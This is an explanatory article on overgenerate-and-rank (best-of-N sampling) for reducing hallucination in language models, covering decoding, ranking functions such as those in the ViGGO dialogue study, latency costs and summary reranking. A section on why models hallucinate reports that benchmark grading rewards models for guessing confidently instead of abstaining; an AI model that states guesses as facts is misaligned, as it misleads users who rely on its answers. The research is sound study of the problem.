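# Overgenerate-and-rank: reducing hallucination by choosing among many outputs, and its cost in real-time use

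## Hallucination, and the idea of generating several outputs and keeping one

Overgenerate-and-rank is a method for reducing errors in machine-written text. A program generates several complete outputs (candidates) for the same input, a scoring function called the ranker scores each one, and the user sees only the candidate with the highest score. Researchers in language generation built the first such systems in the 1990s to turn structured data into sentences. The method is now used with large language models, mostly under the name best-of-N sampling, where N is the number of candidates. One of its uses is to reduce hallucination, the production of fluent statements that are false or unsupported by the source material. The method requires extra computation and can make users wait longer for a reply.

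### How one input yields many outputs

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the input and everything written so far. A separate rule, the decoding method, picks one token. The program appends it and repeats the computation, until the pick is a special token that marks the end. The probability of a whole output $y = (w_1, \dots, w_T)$ for an input $x$ is therefore a product of the step probabilities:

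$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1}, x)$$

Suppose a booking system has to describe a hotel whose record lists its prices as moderate. After the words "The hotel's prices are", the model assigns a probability of 0.6 to "moderate", 0.3 to "high" and 0.1 to "low". Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so it writes "moderate" every time.

Greedy decoding can miss the most probable output, because the most probable next token may lead only to improbable continuations. If token A has probability 0.6 and its best successor 0.5, the pair has probability 0.30. Token B, at 0.4 with a successor at 0.9, gives a pair with probability 0.36, but greedy decoding never finds it because it picks A first. Beam search finds it by keeping the *k* most probable partial outputs at every step, extending each of them, and cutting the list back to *k*. It ends with several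 finished outputs, though these often differ by only a word or two.

Sampling instead draws the next token at random, in proportion to the probabilities. In the hotel example, three runs in ten will give the price as high, which is wrong. A setting called temperature, $T$, controls how adventurous the draws are by reshaping each probability $p_i$:

$$p_i' = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

At $T = 1$ the probabilities don't change. At $T = 0.5$ the three price words have probabilities of about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, and at $T = 2$ about 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19. As $T$ approaches zero, sampling becomes greedy decoding.

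Sampling the same input ten times will therefore usually give several different outputs, only some of them accurate. An early error also tends to spread, because every later token depends on it. Once the output wrongly describes the price as high, the next sentence may recommend the hotel to travellers with large budgets. Greedy decoding does not prevent such errors, because the probabilities reflect which text is likely given the training data. If the model had assigned "high" a probability of 0.6, greedy decoding would have been wrong on every run.

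### Unfaithful and non-factual content

Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, distinguish faithfulness from factuality, which people conflate in everyday talk of hallucination. A text is faithful if it is consistent with the source the model received, and factual if it agrees with the world. In one of their examples of unfaithful content, a news text dates the US approval of the first Ebola vaccine to 2019, but the summary gives 2021. Content can be non-factual whether or not the model received a source, as when a model gives 3 July as the birthday of a man born in autumn.

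An output can have one of these properties without the other. In another of the survey's examples, the source states that clinical trials of a COVID-19 vaccine have started, and the summary adds that China has started them. The source doesn't mention China, so the addition is unfaithful, but it may still be true. A summary that repeats a mistake in its source is faithful but false.

Ji and colleagues divide unfaithful content into intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the source, and extrinsic ones, which the source neither supports nor contradicts. If a record gives only the name "pickwick hotel" and a moderate price range, saying that the price range is high is an intrinsic hallucination, and placing the hotel in San Diego is an extrinsic one. Tolerance for hallucination is very low in summarization and in turning data into text, and higher in open-ended conversation, where designers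 also want to keep the user engaged.

A ranker can compare each candidate with the source if there is one, but otherwise it needs some other evidence of truth.

### Why models hallucinate, and how often

The birthday example above is real. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the open-weight model DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of the first author, Adam Tauman Kalai, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong.

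Their explanation begins with pretraining, the stage in which a model learns the statistics of a huge body of text. They compare writing with an easier-looking task: given a plausible string, decide whether it is valid or an error. Half the test strings are valid ones from the training distribution, and the other half are errors drawn uniformly at random. Any language model can act as a classifier here, by labelling a string valid when the model's probability for it exceeds $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, where $|\mathcal{E}|$ is the number of possible errors. Kalai and colleagues prove that

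$$\text{err} \;\geq\; 2 \cdot \text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta$$

where err is the share of the model's own outputs that are errors, $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is the classifier's share of wrong labels, $|\mathcal{V}|$ is the number of valid strings, and $\delta$ measures how badly calibrated the model is, which they argue is small after pretraining.

Birthdays are close to the worst case. Each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so the term $|\mathcal{V}|/|\mathcal{E}|$ is nearly zero. No pattern connects people to their birthdays, so a classifier can do little better than chance on facts missing from its training data, and the bound on generated errors is high. Kalai and colleagues predict that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a pretrained model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. The reasoning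 goes back to a 1953 statistical method that uses the share of items seen once to estimate the share not seen at all.

All this holds even if the training text contains no errors. It does not hold for a model that always outputs "I don't know", and later training could in principle push models toward saying so when they lack the fact. Kalai and colleagues argue that later training fails to do this because of how models are graded. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or a blank. A guess with a 10% chance of being right is then worth 0.1 points on average and a blank is worth zero, so developers who tune models to such tests reward guessing. If a wrong answer lost a point, the same guess would be worth −0.8. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) give the same two causes in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*,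 the version published in *Nature*. The claim about pretraining is a theorem, while the claim about grading is an argument from incentives that is plausible but harder to test. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* points out that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain.

Abstention now makes a large difference to measured hallucination rates. *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, describes a benchmark of factual recall with 3,000 open-answer questions. Its hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all responses that are not correct, which also include partial answers and refusals. In the firm's *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, launched in October 2026, Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate, at 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11% and Command A+ at 14%. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%.

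These percentages are shares of the questions a model doesn't answer correctly, not of all questions. A model that gets 60 of 100 questions right and has an 11% hallucination rate gives about four wrong answers, and declines or only partly answers the other 36.

Progress has been quick. The original test, *AA-Omniscience* (2025), had 6,000 questions and a net score from −100 to 100, where zero means a model is wrong as often as it is right. The best model at the time scored 4.8, and only three models scored above zero. The best score on v1.1 is 54, even though Artificial Analysis made that version harder by removing the questions most models could already answer.

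### Two steps: generate, then select

Overgenerate-and-rank leaves the model as it is and works on its outputs. In the first step the system generates N candidates $y_1, \dots, y_N$ for the input $x$, usually by sampling. In the second, a ranker $s$ scores each one and the system outputs the winner:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{i \in \{1,\dots,N\}} s(x, y_i)$$

For the hotel, a ranker could count how many facts in each candidate disagree with the record and prefer the candidate with the fewest. Researchers sometimes call this "control" over a model, in the narrow sense of constraining what reaches the user. The model is still just as likely to write that the prices are high, but the system tries to avoid showing that output.

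The inequality from Kalai and colleagues offers a partial reason why selecting should be easier than writing. Leaving aside the two small terms, a model's error rate as a writer is at least twice its error rate as a judge of validity. But the theorem tests the judge on errors picked at random from all the plausible ones, whereas a ranker has to catch errors to which the generator assigned high probability, and those may well be harder to catch. The judge also does badly on facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays.

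The first rankers scored sentences on how common their wording was, not on whether they were true. *Generation that Exploits Corpus-Based Statistical Knowledge* (Langkilde and Knight, 1998) described Nitrogen, a system that turned a meaning representation (structured data encoding a sentence's content) into English. Hand-written rules produced every phrasing they could. For an input meaning roughly "eat, by dogs, a bone", with no tense given, the possibilities included "The dogs ate the bone", "Dogs will eat a bone" and "Dogs eat bone". Nitrogen stored them in a word lattice, a branching diagram in which each path is a sentence. A statistical program then chose the path whose word pairs were most frequent in a large collection of English text.

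The rules could be crude because word counts were used to choose among their outputs. For nouns ending in a consonant plus "o", the rules generated both plurals, and the word counts favoured "photos" over "photoes", so nobody had to list which nouns take which ending. Langkilde and Knight wrote that "purposeful overgeneration becomes a strength". In a Japanese–English translation system, the lattices often held trillions of variants, most of them awkward. Langkilde and Knight acknowledge that word-pair counts cannot detect a failure of agreement between words that are far apart.

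The next step was to train the ranker on human ratings. *Evaluating a Trainable Sentence Planner for a Spoken Dialogue System* (Rambow, Rogati and Walker, 2001) describes an automated telephone travel agent that had to cover several goals in one turn, such as confirming a flight from Newark to Dallas while requesting a departure time. The system generated up to 20 random plans for combining these goals into sentences. Its ranker had been trained on the judgments of two people, who ranked up to 20 versions of each of 100 turns.

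Sixty colleagues then rated the results from 1 to 5 for being clear, well-formed and appropriate. The ranked output averaged 3.9, level with the hand-written templates already in use, and two rule-based planners got 3.4 and 3.5. The random planner on its own averaged 2.7 and produced lines like "What time would you, traveling from Newark to Dallas, like to leave?" It also supplied the candidates for the ranked output, so ranking accounts for the whole difference between 2.7 and 3.9.

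When generators became neural networks, they began to drop and repeat facts, and researchers began using the ranker to check content. In *Stochastic Language Generation in Dialogue using Recurrent Neural Networks*, Wen, Gašić and colleagues (2015) trained a network to produce restaurant information and sampled candidates from it token by token. Their ranker added up four penalties. Two came from language models that read the sentence forwards and backwards, and a third came from a classifier that checked whether the sentence expressed the required act and attributes. The fourth was the number of missing or redundant attributes, multiplied by 100 so that it would outweigh the others.

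On 1,039 test inputs with 1,848 attributes in total, choosing one of 20 candidates left an average of zero attribute errors across ten trained networks. An older system by Oh and Rudnicky, which Wen and colleagues rebuilt and gave the same heavy penalty for errors, left 47.8 in its best configuration. With a penalty that large, an error usually remains only when all 20 candidates contain errors, so the gap probably reflects better candidates more than better ranking. The zero should be treated with some caution, because Wen and colleagues graded the output with the same error count that their ranker minimized.

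Best-of-N, a name from the era of large language models, means drawing N samples and keeping the best. Niu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence*, credit Cobbe and colleagues with the standard version, in which a model writes many solutions to a mathematics problem and a separately trained verifier ranks them. Dialogue researchers kept the older term, overgenerate-and-rank, which Ramirez, Aggarwal and colleagues (2023) use in *Controllable Generation of Dialogue Acts for Dialogue Systems* for a system that picks among replies generated by prompting.

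### The conflict with real-time use

Researchers have long criticized overgeneration for the computation it requires. Wen and colleagues made this complaint about Oh and Rudnicky's system, and Niu and colleagues estimate that the computation for generating and ranking grows roughly in proportion to N, the number of outputs. In a live conversation, the delay matters as much as the expense.

Latency is the time a user waits for a response. Time to first token is the wait until the first piece of that response appears. Streaming means showing or speaking the output as the model generates it. This hides most of the latency because people can start reading or listening almost at once.

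A system that compares finished outputs cannot show any of its reply until it has completed all the candidates and chosen one. If a model needs 0.3 seconds for its first token and four seconds for a full reply, streaming lets the user start reading after 0.3 seconds. With overgenerate-and-rank, the user waits four seconds plus the scoring time, even if there is enough hardware to generate all the candidates in parallel. On a phone call, the caller hears silence during that wait.

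## A full example: choosing among ten dialogue replies

The extra wait is worthwhile only if the chosen reply is much better than a single attempt. Ramirez and colleagues measured the difference in 2023, in the fullest early test of overgenerate-and-rank with prompted language models. Their system wrote replies for conversations about video games, and each reply had to serve a specified purpose and include specified facts.

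### From a game's record to ten candidates

The input is a meaning representation with two parts. One is a dialogue act, meaning what the reply should do in the conversation, such as recommending a game or asking a question. The other is a list of attributes with their values. The first example in the paper has four:

- name: Call of Duty: Advanced Warfare
- rating: excellent
- developer: Sledgehammer Games
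- age rating: M (for Mature)

If the dialogue act is *give_opinion*, a suitable reply calls the game one of the best the speaker has played and praises the developer's M-rated games. If it is *recommend*, the reply should suggest the game to someone who seems to like that kind of game. If it is *inform*, a plain description is enough. All three replies express the same four facts, so a reply can be accurate and still perform the wrong act.

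The example comes from *ViGGO*, a corpus that Juraska, Bowden and Walker (2019) built from the records of more than 100 games. Crowdworkers wrote its 6,900 replies, which cover nine dialogue acts and 14 attributes. Ramirez and colleagues made their own test set of 360 ViGGO inputs, 40 for each act. Their main model was Jurassic-1 Jumbo, an AI21 Labs language model with about 175 billion parameters. They prompted it with one, five or ten worked examples, all with the same act as the new input, and did not train it for the task.

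Language models are trained on far more ordinary prose than lists of attributes, so Ramirez and colleagues first turned each list into rough text, which they call a pseudo-reference. They dropped the attribute names, joined the values, and turned yes/no attributes into short phrases such as "no multiplayer". The record above becomes "Call of Duty: Advanced Warfare excellent Sledgehammer Games M for Mature".

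They tried eight prompt formats. The best one presents the task as rewriting. Each worked example contains a pseudo-reference, introduced as "a text", then a line introducing a rewrite of it as a particular dialogue act, such as *suggest*, and then the reply that a crowdworker wrote. The prompt ends with the new pseudo-reference and an unfinished introductory line, which the model continues. Sampling ten times at a temperature of 0.7 gives ten candidates per input, or 3,600 for the whole test set.

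### Scoring a candidate

Write $y$ for a candidate, $d$ for the required act and $a$ for the attributes. The best candidate is the most probable one given the input, and Bayes' rule splits that probability into parts that are easier to estimate:

$$p(y \mid d, a) = \frac{p(d \mid y, a)\; p(a \mid y)\; p(y)}{p(d, a)}$$

Ramirez and colleagues leave out the denominator. It depends only on the input, so it is the same for all ten candidates, and dropping it can't change their order.

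The term $p(d \mid y, a)$ is the probability that the candidate performs the required act. Ramirez and colleagues estimated it by fine-tuning BERT, a small language model often used for classification. Their first version was trained only on the ViGGO training data, and it often had low confidence when classifying Jurassic-1's outputs, many of which fitted none of the nine acts. They added a tenth class, "other", and labelled another 1,000 model outputs by hand. The final classifier had an average F1 score of 0.97, where 1 means no mistakes, but only 0.78 on the "other" class.

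People don't always agree about these acts either. When Juraska and colleagues asked two annotators to name the act of sample replies, their answers differed from the intended act in 7% of cases, mostly because *recommend* and *suggest* are similar. 100% dialogue-act accuracy therefore means complete agreement with the classifier, but human readers might well dispute a few of the labels.

The term $p(a \mid y)$ stands for semantic accuracy, which is one minus the slot error rate. A slot is an attribute and its value. Juraska and colleagues define the slot error rate as the share of slots that the system missed, got wrong or hallucinated, and they estimate it with hand-written rules. A reply about Call of Duty that leaves out the developer misses one of four slots, so its semantic accuracy is 0.75. The formula uses this value as a probability, although it is not really one.

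Ramirez and colleagues used GPT-2, an older language model, to estimate $p(y)$, the probability of the sentence regardless of the input. Awkward sentences are improbable, so this term measures fluency.

In pilot runs, the slot rules often failed to detect hallucinations, so the researchers added another score to catch them. BLEU, a measure from machine translation, counts how many of a text's words and short word sequences also occur in a human-written reference. No such reference exists when a system is running, so the researchers compared each candidate with the pseudo-reference instead and called the result pseudo-BLEU. An invented claim usually adds words that are not in the record, which lowers the score.

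These four made-up candidates for the Call of Duty record show what each score can detect. The required act is *give_opinion*. The last column counts only single words, whereas BLEU also counts longer sequences.

| | Candidate | Act | Slots expressed | Words found in the pseudo-reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | I love Call of Duty: Advanced Warfare. Sledgehammer Games makes the best M-rated games. | opinion | 4 of 4 | 7 of 14 |
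| B | I love Call of Duty: Advanced Warfare. It's a superb M-rated game. | opinion | 3 of 4 | 5 of 12 |
| C | I love Call of Duty: Advanced Warfare. Sledgehammer Games makes the best M-rated games, and the soundtrack won three awards. | opinion | 4 of 4 | 7 of 20 |
| D | Since you like M-rated games from Sledgehammer Games, have you tried the excellent Call of Duty: Advanced Warfare? | recommendation | 4 of 4 | 8 of 18 |

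The classifier should catch D, and the slot rules should catch B. Neither is set up to catch C, because awards are not one of the 14 attributes. Pseudo-BLEU does separate C from A, but it also lowers a candidate's score for harmless words such as "I love".

### Six ways to combine the scores

Ramirez and colleagues compared six ranking functions, named RF1 to RF5 and RF2-DA, a variant. Two of them use Beyond-BLEU, a measure of similarity in meaning, again with the pseudo-reference in place of a human one. Beyond-BLEU needs no hand-written rules, whereas someone has to write slot rules for every new subject. On ViGGO, its correlation with the slot rules was 0.52, compared with 0.08 for pseudo-BLEU.

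The table shows the share of inputs for which the chosen reply was "perfect", meaning it had the right act and no slot errors. The other two test sets cover televisions and laptops. Jurassic-1 generated all the replies, with ten examples in the rewriting prompt.

| Function | How it combines the scores | ViGGO | Televisions | Laptops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RF1 | act × slots × fluency | 79.17% | 85.40% | 49.25% |
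| RF2 | act × slots × pseudo-BLEU × fluency | 78.33% | 88.19% | 57.29% |
| RF2-DA | the same four scores, in strict order | 85.56% | 98.85% | 80.95% |
| RF3 | act × pseudo-Beyond-BLEU × fluency | 62.78% | 73.96% | 35.55% |
| RF4 | pseudo-Beyond-BLEU alone | 60.55% | 90.14% | 61.79% |
| RF5 | pseudo-BLEU alone | 44.22% | 63.45% | 42.38% |

RF2-DA wins everywhere, and it uses exactly the same information as RF2. The only difference is that it applies the scores one after another:

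1. Keep the candidates with the required act. If there are none, keep those in the "other" class, and if there are none of those either, keep all ten.
2. Of these, keep the ones with the highest semantic accuracy.
3. Of these, keep the ones with the highest pseudo-BLEU.
4. Output the most fluent of whatever is left.

In the made-up example, the first step eliminates D, the second eliminates B and the third eliminates C, which leaves A. The function never rejects all ten candidates, although Ramirez and colleagues' conference poster describes each step as a filter. If all ten have errors, the user still gets the least bad one.

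Multiplication allows a high score on one criterion to make up for a low score on another. Suppose A and B are equally certain to be opinions, and their fluency scores are 0.4 and 0.6 out of 1. Ignoring pseudo-BLEU, A's product is 1 × 0.4 = 0.40 and B's is 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.45. The system would choose B because it is more fluent, even though it omits the developer. Under strict order, fluency only matters between candidates tied on everything else.

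Semantic accuracy probably rose because the second step stopped fluency from outweighing a missing or wrong slot. Ramirez and colleagues credit the priority given to the dialogue act, but this is doubtful because there was almost no room to improve the choice of act. In their own results, RF1 and RF2 already chose a reply with the right act every time on the television and laptop inputs, and at least 99% of the time on ViGGO.

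The laptop results for RF3 and RF4 support the same conclusion. RF4 uses pseudo-Beyond-BLEU alone, and RF3 multiplies it by the act and fluency scores. The share of perfect replies was 61.79% with RF4 and 35.55% with RF3. Most of this difference must come from the fluency score, because 99.71% of the laptop candidates already had the right act before ranking, so the act score could rarely affect the choice.

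Fluency is a poor guide to accuracy here, and might even be a harmful one, because leaving out an awkward fact, such as a processor name, often makes a sentence more natural.

### How much ranking helped

Ramirez and colleagues also averaged the results over all ten candidates for each input, which shows how a system would do on average if it sampled one reply and used it without ranking. They did the same for models they fine-tuned on 5 to 100 ViGGO examples per dialogue act.

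| System | Perfect before ranking | Perfect after ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Jurassic-1, ten examples in the prompt, ViGGO | 37.2% | 85.6% |
| Jurassic-1, ten examples in the prompt, televisions | 65.30% | 98.85% |
| Jurassic-1, ten examples in the prompt, laptops | 36.35% | 80.95% |
| Fine-tuned on 5 examples per act, ViGGO | 9.10% | 38.88% |
| Fine-tuned on 25 examples per act, ViGGO | 16.39% | 62.22% |
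| Fine-tuned on 50 examples per act, ViGGO | 29.10% | 71.94% |
| Fine-tuned on 100 examples per act, ViGGO | 40% | 78.61% |

For the prompted model on ViGGO, ranking raised the share of replies with the right act from 84.3% to 100%, and semantic accuracy from 76% to 94.7%. Ranking also helped more than quadrupling the training data. A model fine-tuned on 25 examples per act did much better with ranking than a model fine-tuned on 100 examples per act did without it.

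The prompt also mattered, and its effect was larger after ranking than before. With ten examples written as plain attribute–value pairs instead of rewriting tasks, 32.0% of the candidates were perfect, about five points fewer than with the best prompt. After ranking, the gap was 15 points, at 70.6% against 85.6%. A prompt's average quality therefore only partly predicts how well it will do with a ranker. The spread of good candidates across inputs also matters, since ten perfect candidates for one input are no more useful than one.

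Stronger models scored close to the maximum after ranking. GPT-3 produced perfect replies for 99.44% of the ViGGO inputs when the prompt included a definition of the dialogue act, and ChatGPT managed 98.89%. GPT-3 was best on televisions, at 99.57%, and ChatGPT on laptops, at 97.08%. Ramirez and colleagues give no figures before ranking for these two models, so it is unclear how much ranking helped, and the models might have done nearly as well with one attempt. At least one of the ChatGPT figures for ViGGO must be wrong, because a score of 100% on both acts and slots is incompatible with only 98.89% of replies being perfect.

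GPT-Neo, a small model with 1.3 billion parameters, did far worse. Its best ViGGO result was 64.17%. With the ten-example rewriting prompt it got only 17.78%, and just 35.56% of the chosen replies had the required act. RF2-DA always chooses a candidate with the required act if there is one, so for nearly two thirds of the inputs the classifier found no such candidate among the ten, and a different ranking function could not have helped.

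On the original ViGGO test set, the best slot error rate was 0.15%, compared with 0.46% for the best earlier systems, which were trained on thousands of examples. But the wording was much less like the crowdworkers', with a BLEU score of 14.79 against their replies, where earlier systems had reached 53.60. Because there are many ways to praise a game, this difference matters little if the aim is accuracy.

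### The scorers are also the graders

The same classifier and slot rules both select the replies and grade them. Both make mistakes, and RF2-DA is likely to choose a candidate that they wrongly score highly. Some of the rise from 37.2% to 85.6% may therefore come from bad replies that were scored too highly. Wen and colleagues' result of zero errors had the same weakness. The comparison between ranking functions isn't quite fair either, because RF4 and RF5 use neither of the scores that decide the grade.

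Human checks are therefore especially important. Two expert annotators read 100 of the replies that the system had chosen from ChatGPT's candidates. They found no wrong acts, slot errors or hallucinations, and they agreed on every reply. This is good evidence that ChatGPT's scores are real, although zero errors in 100 replies is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 3%. It is less informative about Jurassic-1, the model used for the before-and-after comparison, because its weaker candidates left many more chances for scoring errors.

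### Hallucinations that the slot rules miss

The ranker's rules can detect a missing slot by searching the reply for its value, here "Sledgehammer Games". They can't search for an invented fact in the same way, because it could be about anything and the rules cover only 14 attributes.

The same laboratory had already studied information added in replies, without ranking the replies. In *Jurassic is (almost) All You Need*, Reed, Li and colleagues (2021) tested Jurassic-1 and GPT-Neo on 100 ViGGO inputs and asked annotators whether any added information was true. Jurassic-1 added true information in 29% of its replies and false information in 2%, compared with 16% and 12% for GPT-Neo. A ranker that penalizes every addition would remove true information as well as false.

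In the 2023 study, three annotators labelled the hallucinations in the 360 ViGGO replies that each function chose. Ramirez and colleagues report 34 for RF1, 19 for RF2, 26 for RF3, 40 for RF4 and 14 for RF5, but give no separate count for RF2-DA. As the researchers had hoped, the two functions with the lowest counts both include pseudo-BLEU.

But their summary of these counts reverses the result, giving a mean of 31.67 hallucinations for the three functions with pseudo-BLEU and 19.67 for the three without. By the counts above, the functions without pseudo-BLEU average 33.3, and those with it could average 31.67 only if RF2-DA had 62 hallucinations.

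Most likely the two means are swapped and one of the counts has the wrong label. If the 26 belongs to RF2-DA and RF3 had 21, the means are exactly 19.67 with pseudo-BLEU and 31.67 without it. A t-test on those six numbers gives *t* = 1.82, the value in the paper. If so, pseudo-BLEU cut hallucinations by more than a third, but with only three functions in each group, the difference is not statistically significant (*p* = .14).

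It would also mean that the best function still let through 26 hallucinations in 360 replies. A reply can contain such a hallucination and still count as perfect in the tables above, because the grade covers only acts and slots. RF5 had the fewest hallucinations but also the fewest perfect ViGGO replies, so choosing the candidate closest to the record's words is not enough. RF5's replies had the right act only 75.28% of the time and a semantic accuracy of 81.66%.

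### Other rankers for the same kind of task

An alternative to hand-written rules is to train a model to recognize errors. Harkous, Groves and Saffari (2020), in *Have Your Text and Use It Too!*, did this for DataTuner, a system that fine-tunes GPT-2 to turn data into text. They made their classifier's training data by automatically damaging correct texts. They deleted the shortest sentence to imitate an omission and inserted a sentence from a different text to imitate a hallucination. They also repeated sentences and swapped values, for instance by replacing one name with another from the same record.

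DataTuner produces five candidates by beam search. Candidates that the classifier labels "accurate" rank above the others, and GPT-2's score only breaks ties. RF2-DA used the same kind of strict ordering three years later. Ramirez and colleagues point out that such classifiers need a large training set, so a developer with only ten examples can't use them.

Harkous and colleagues graded the ViGGO replies with their own classifier, with hand-written slot rules, and by asking crowdworkers about 150 of them. For comparison, they included the system from the original ViGGO paper, which uses slot rules to choose among ten candidates. The table shows the share of replies that each grading method judged accurate.

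| System | Trained classifier | Slot rules | Crowdworkers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DataTuner without reranking | 92.8% | 82.3% | 82.7% |
| DataTuner, reranked with the classifier | 97.2% | 74.5% | 86.0% |
| Juraska and colleagues' system, reranked with slot rules | 92.8% | 90.9% | 80.7% |

Each reranked system looks best on the measure that selected its replies. Reranking with the classifier lowered DataTuner's score under the slot rules by almost eight points, while the crowdworkers rated it slightly higher. To check which measure was more reliable, two of the researchers labelled 120 ViGGO texts by hand. The classifier matched their labels on 92.5% of the texts and the rules on 88.3%. Neither that difference nor the crowdworkers' preference for DataTuner over the older system was statistically significant on ViGGO, though both were on some of the other datasets.

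The gap between 97.2% and 86.0% gives a rough idea of how much a ranker's own score can overstate the quality of the replies it selects. Careless crowdworkers may account for some of the gap, but it is still a good reason to treat Jurassic-1's 85.56% with caution.

All these rankers are given what the reply is supposed to contain. In *Reranking Overgenerated Responses for End-to-End Task-Oriented Dialogue Systems*, Hu, Vulić and colleagues (2022) built a ranker that uses only the conversation so far, for a system that helps users with tasks such as booking restaurants and hotels. To train it, they sampled replies for past conversations in which the correct reply was known. They labelled a sampled reply good if it was at least as similar to the correct reply as the greedy reply was, and bad otherwise.

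With 20 candidates, their best general-purpose ranker raised the BLEU score from 18.0 for greedy decoding to 20.0. Picking a candidate at random would have given 15.8, so the ranker had to add 2.2 points just to match greedy decoding. There was room for much more improvement. In a separate experiment on development data, always choosing the candidate most similar to the correct reply scored 16.2 points higher than greedy decoding. Most of the benefit came from the first ten candidates.

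Human judges noticed little difference between the rankers' replies and those from greedy decoding. Six people compared replies from 100 conversations. They preferred one type of ranker to greedy decoding 57.8% of the time and the other type 49.5%. They often disagreed because the replies were so alike. We can also learn little about hallucination from these results, because BLEU measures resemblance to one particular reply.

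Hu and colleagues trained a ranker with a common method, teaching it to pick out the real reply from a set of unrelated ones. It chose correctly 77.2% of the time, but when they used it to choose among candidates for the same conversation, the results were worse than greedy decoding. Candidates from one model differ in small details, so a ranker needs to be trained on those differences. Ramirez and colleagues similarly found that their act classifier improved after training on real model outputs.

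More recent work on ViGGO has concentrated on the input. In *Impact of enriched meaning representations for language generation in dialogue tasks*, Vázquez and Torres (2026) fine-tuned GPT-2 on ViGGO and three other dialogue datasets, adding a worked example to each input. This helped most on complex tasks and on small, varied datasets. One of their measures, dialogue-act accuracy, comes from Ramirez and colleagues. Their comparison of measures is relevant to building a ranker, because measures trained on human ratings could detect omissions that those based on sentence embeddings (numerical representations of meaning) often missed. Their slot measure counts only how many of the input's values appear in the output, so candidate C could still get full marks despite its invented awards.

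## Ranking against a source text: summaries and translations

A game's record lists every fact that belongs in the reply, so a ranker can look for each one. A news article contains far more facts than its summary should, and the summary may word them in any way, so a ranker has to check whether each claim in the summary follows from the article and can't just count slots. For a translation, it has to check whether two sentences in different languages mean the same thing.

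### An early failure with entailment models

An entailment model reads two texts and estimates the probability that the second follows from the first. Falke, Ribeiro and colleagues (2019), in *Ranking Generated Summaries by Correctness*, were the first to rerank summaries with such models. They scored a summary $S$ with sentences $s_1, \dots, s_n$ against an article $D$ as follows:

$$\sigma(S) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \max_{d \in D} N(d, s_j)$$

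Here $N(d, s_j)$ is the probability that the article sentence $d$ entails the summary sentence $s_j$. The formula takes the maximum over article sentences because one supporting sentence is enough, and the average over summary sentences because each of them needs support.

This score has two weaknesses even if the entailment model is perfect. A summary sentence that combines facts from two article sentences gets a low score, since neither entails it alone. Averaging can also hide an invented sentence. A summary with four sentences at 0.99 and an invented one at 0.05 averages 0.80, so it ranks above a correct summary whose five sentences each get 0.75.

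Crowdworkers read 100 summaries from each of three systems and found errors in 8%, 25% and 26% of them, respectively. One summary described Prince George as "due to give birth to her second child" because the system had joined the start of a sentence about him to the end of a clause about his mother.

To test the rankers, Falke and colleagues took five candidate summaries for each of 200 articles, and crowdworkers labelled all 1,000 summaries. For 107 articles, the five included both correct and incorrect summaries, so ranking could make a difference. The table shows how often the top choice was incorrect for those articles, and how many top choices each ranker changed from incorrect to correct or the reverse.

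| Ranker | Incorrect top choices | Corrected | Spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the summarizer's own order) | 42.1% | | |
| Random choice | 50.7% | 16 | 26 |
| DA | 51.4% | 13 | 23 |
| SSE | 45.8% | 18 | 22 |
| ESIM | 39.3% | 23 | 20 |
| InferSent | 38.3% | 24 | 20 |
| BERT | 28.0% | 25 | 10 |

BERT was clearly the best, but it still chose an incorrect summary for 30 of the 107 articles, although each had a correct candidate.

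The researchers used ESIM for the final test because they didn't have the fine-tuned BERT model when they did the manual evaluation. ESIM chose from 100 candidates for each of 100 new articles, and the share of incorrect summaries rose from 26% to 29%. ESIM had been the best model at comparing pairs of single sentences but came third at ranking summaries, so Wan, Liu and colleagues (2023) are only partly right when they write, in *Faithfulness-Aware Decoding Strategies for Abstractive Summarization*, that the best-ranking model made things worse. The increase could also easily be chance, since ESIM corrected 11 summaries and spoiled 14. The test shows that ESIM didn't help, but not whether BERT would have.

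Each of the 373 sentence pairs contained a correct and an incorrect summary of the same article sentence. ESIM failed to prefer the correct one in 32.4% of pairs and BERT in 35.9%, compared with 16.1% for people. In one pair, the article sentence reported that a house built for the former Australian prime minister Malcolm Fraser had opened for inspection a day after his death. The incorrect summary said that the home "was built for inspection, just a day after his sudden passing". All five models gave this summary an entailment probability of at least 96%.

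Falke and colleagues suggest two reasons: the models were trained on datasets unlike news text, and entailment models often rely on shortcuts such as word overlap. Every word in the Prince George summary also appears in the article sentence, so a model that relies on overlap will miss errors made by recombining the source's words.

Later researchers tried to fix these faults. *Looking Beyond Sentence-Level Natural Language Inference for Downstream Tasks*, a 2020 follow-up, found that a model trained on short premises could rank sentence pairs reasonably well but not summaries of long documents, and that training on longer premises helped. *Fine-Grained Natural Language Inference Based Faithfulness Evaluation for Diverse Summarisation Tasks* (2024) adds article sentences to the premise one at a time, so that several can support a claim together. *Evaluating Factuality in Generation with Dependency-level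 Entailment* (2020) introduced DAE, which checks individual grammatical relations, such as the one between "give birth" and its subject.

In the question-answering check from *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries* (2020), one model writes questions about the summary and another answers them twice, once from the source and once from the summary. The score measures how well the answers agree. For example, "Who is due to give birth?" would get "the duchess" from the article and "Prince George" from the summary. This method beat the entailment models on the 373 pairs. But it misses any invention that no question covers, and a wrong answer can lower the score of a correct summary.

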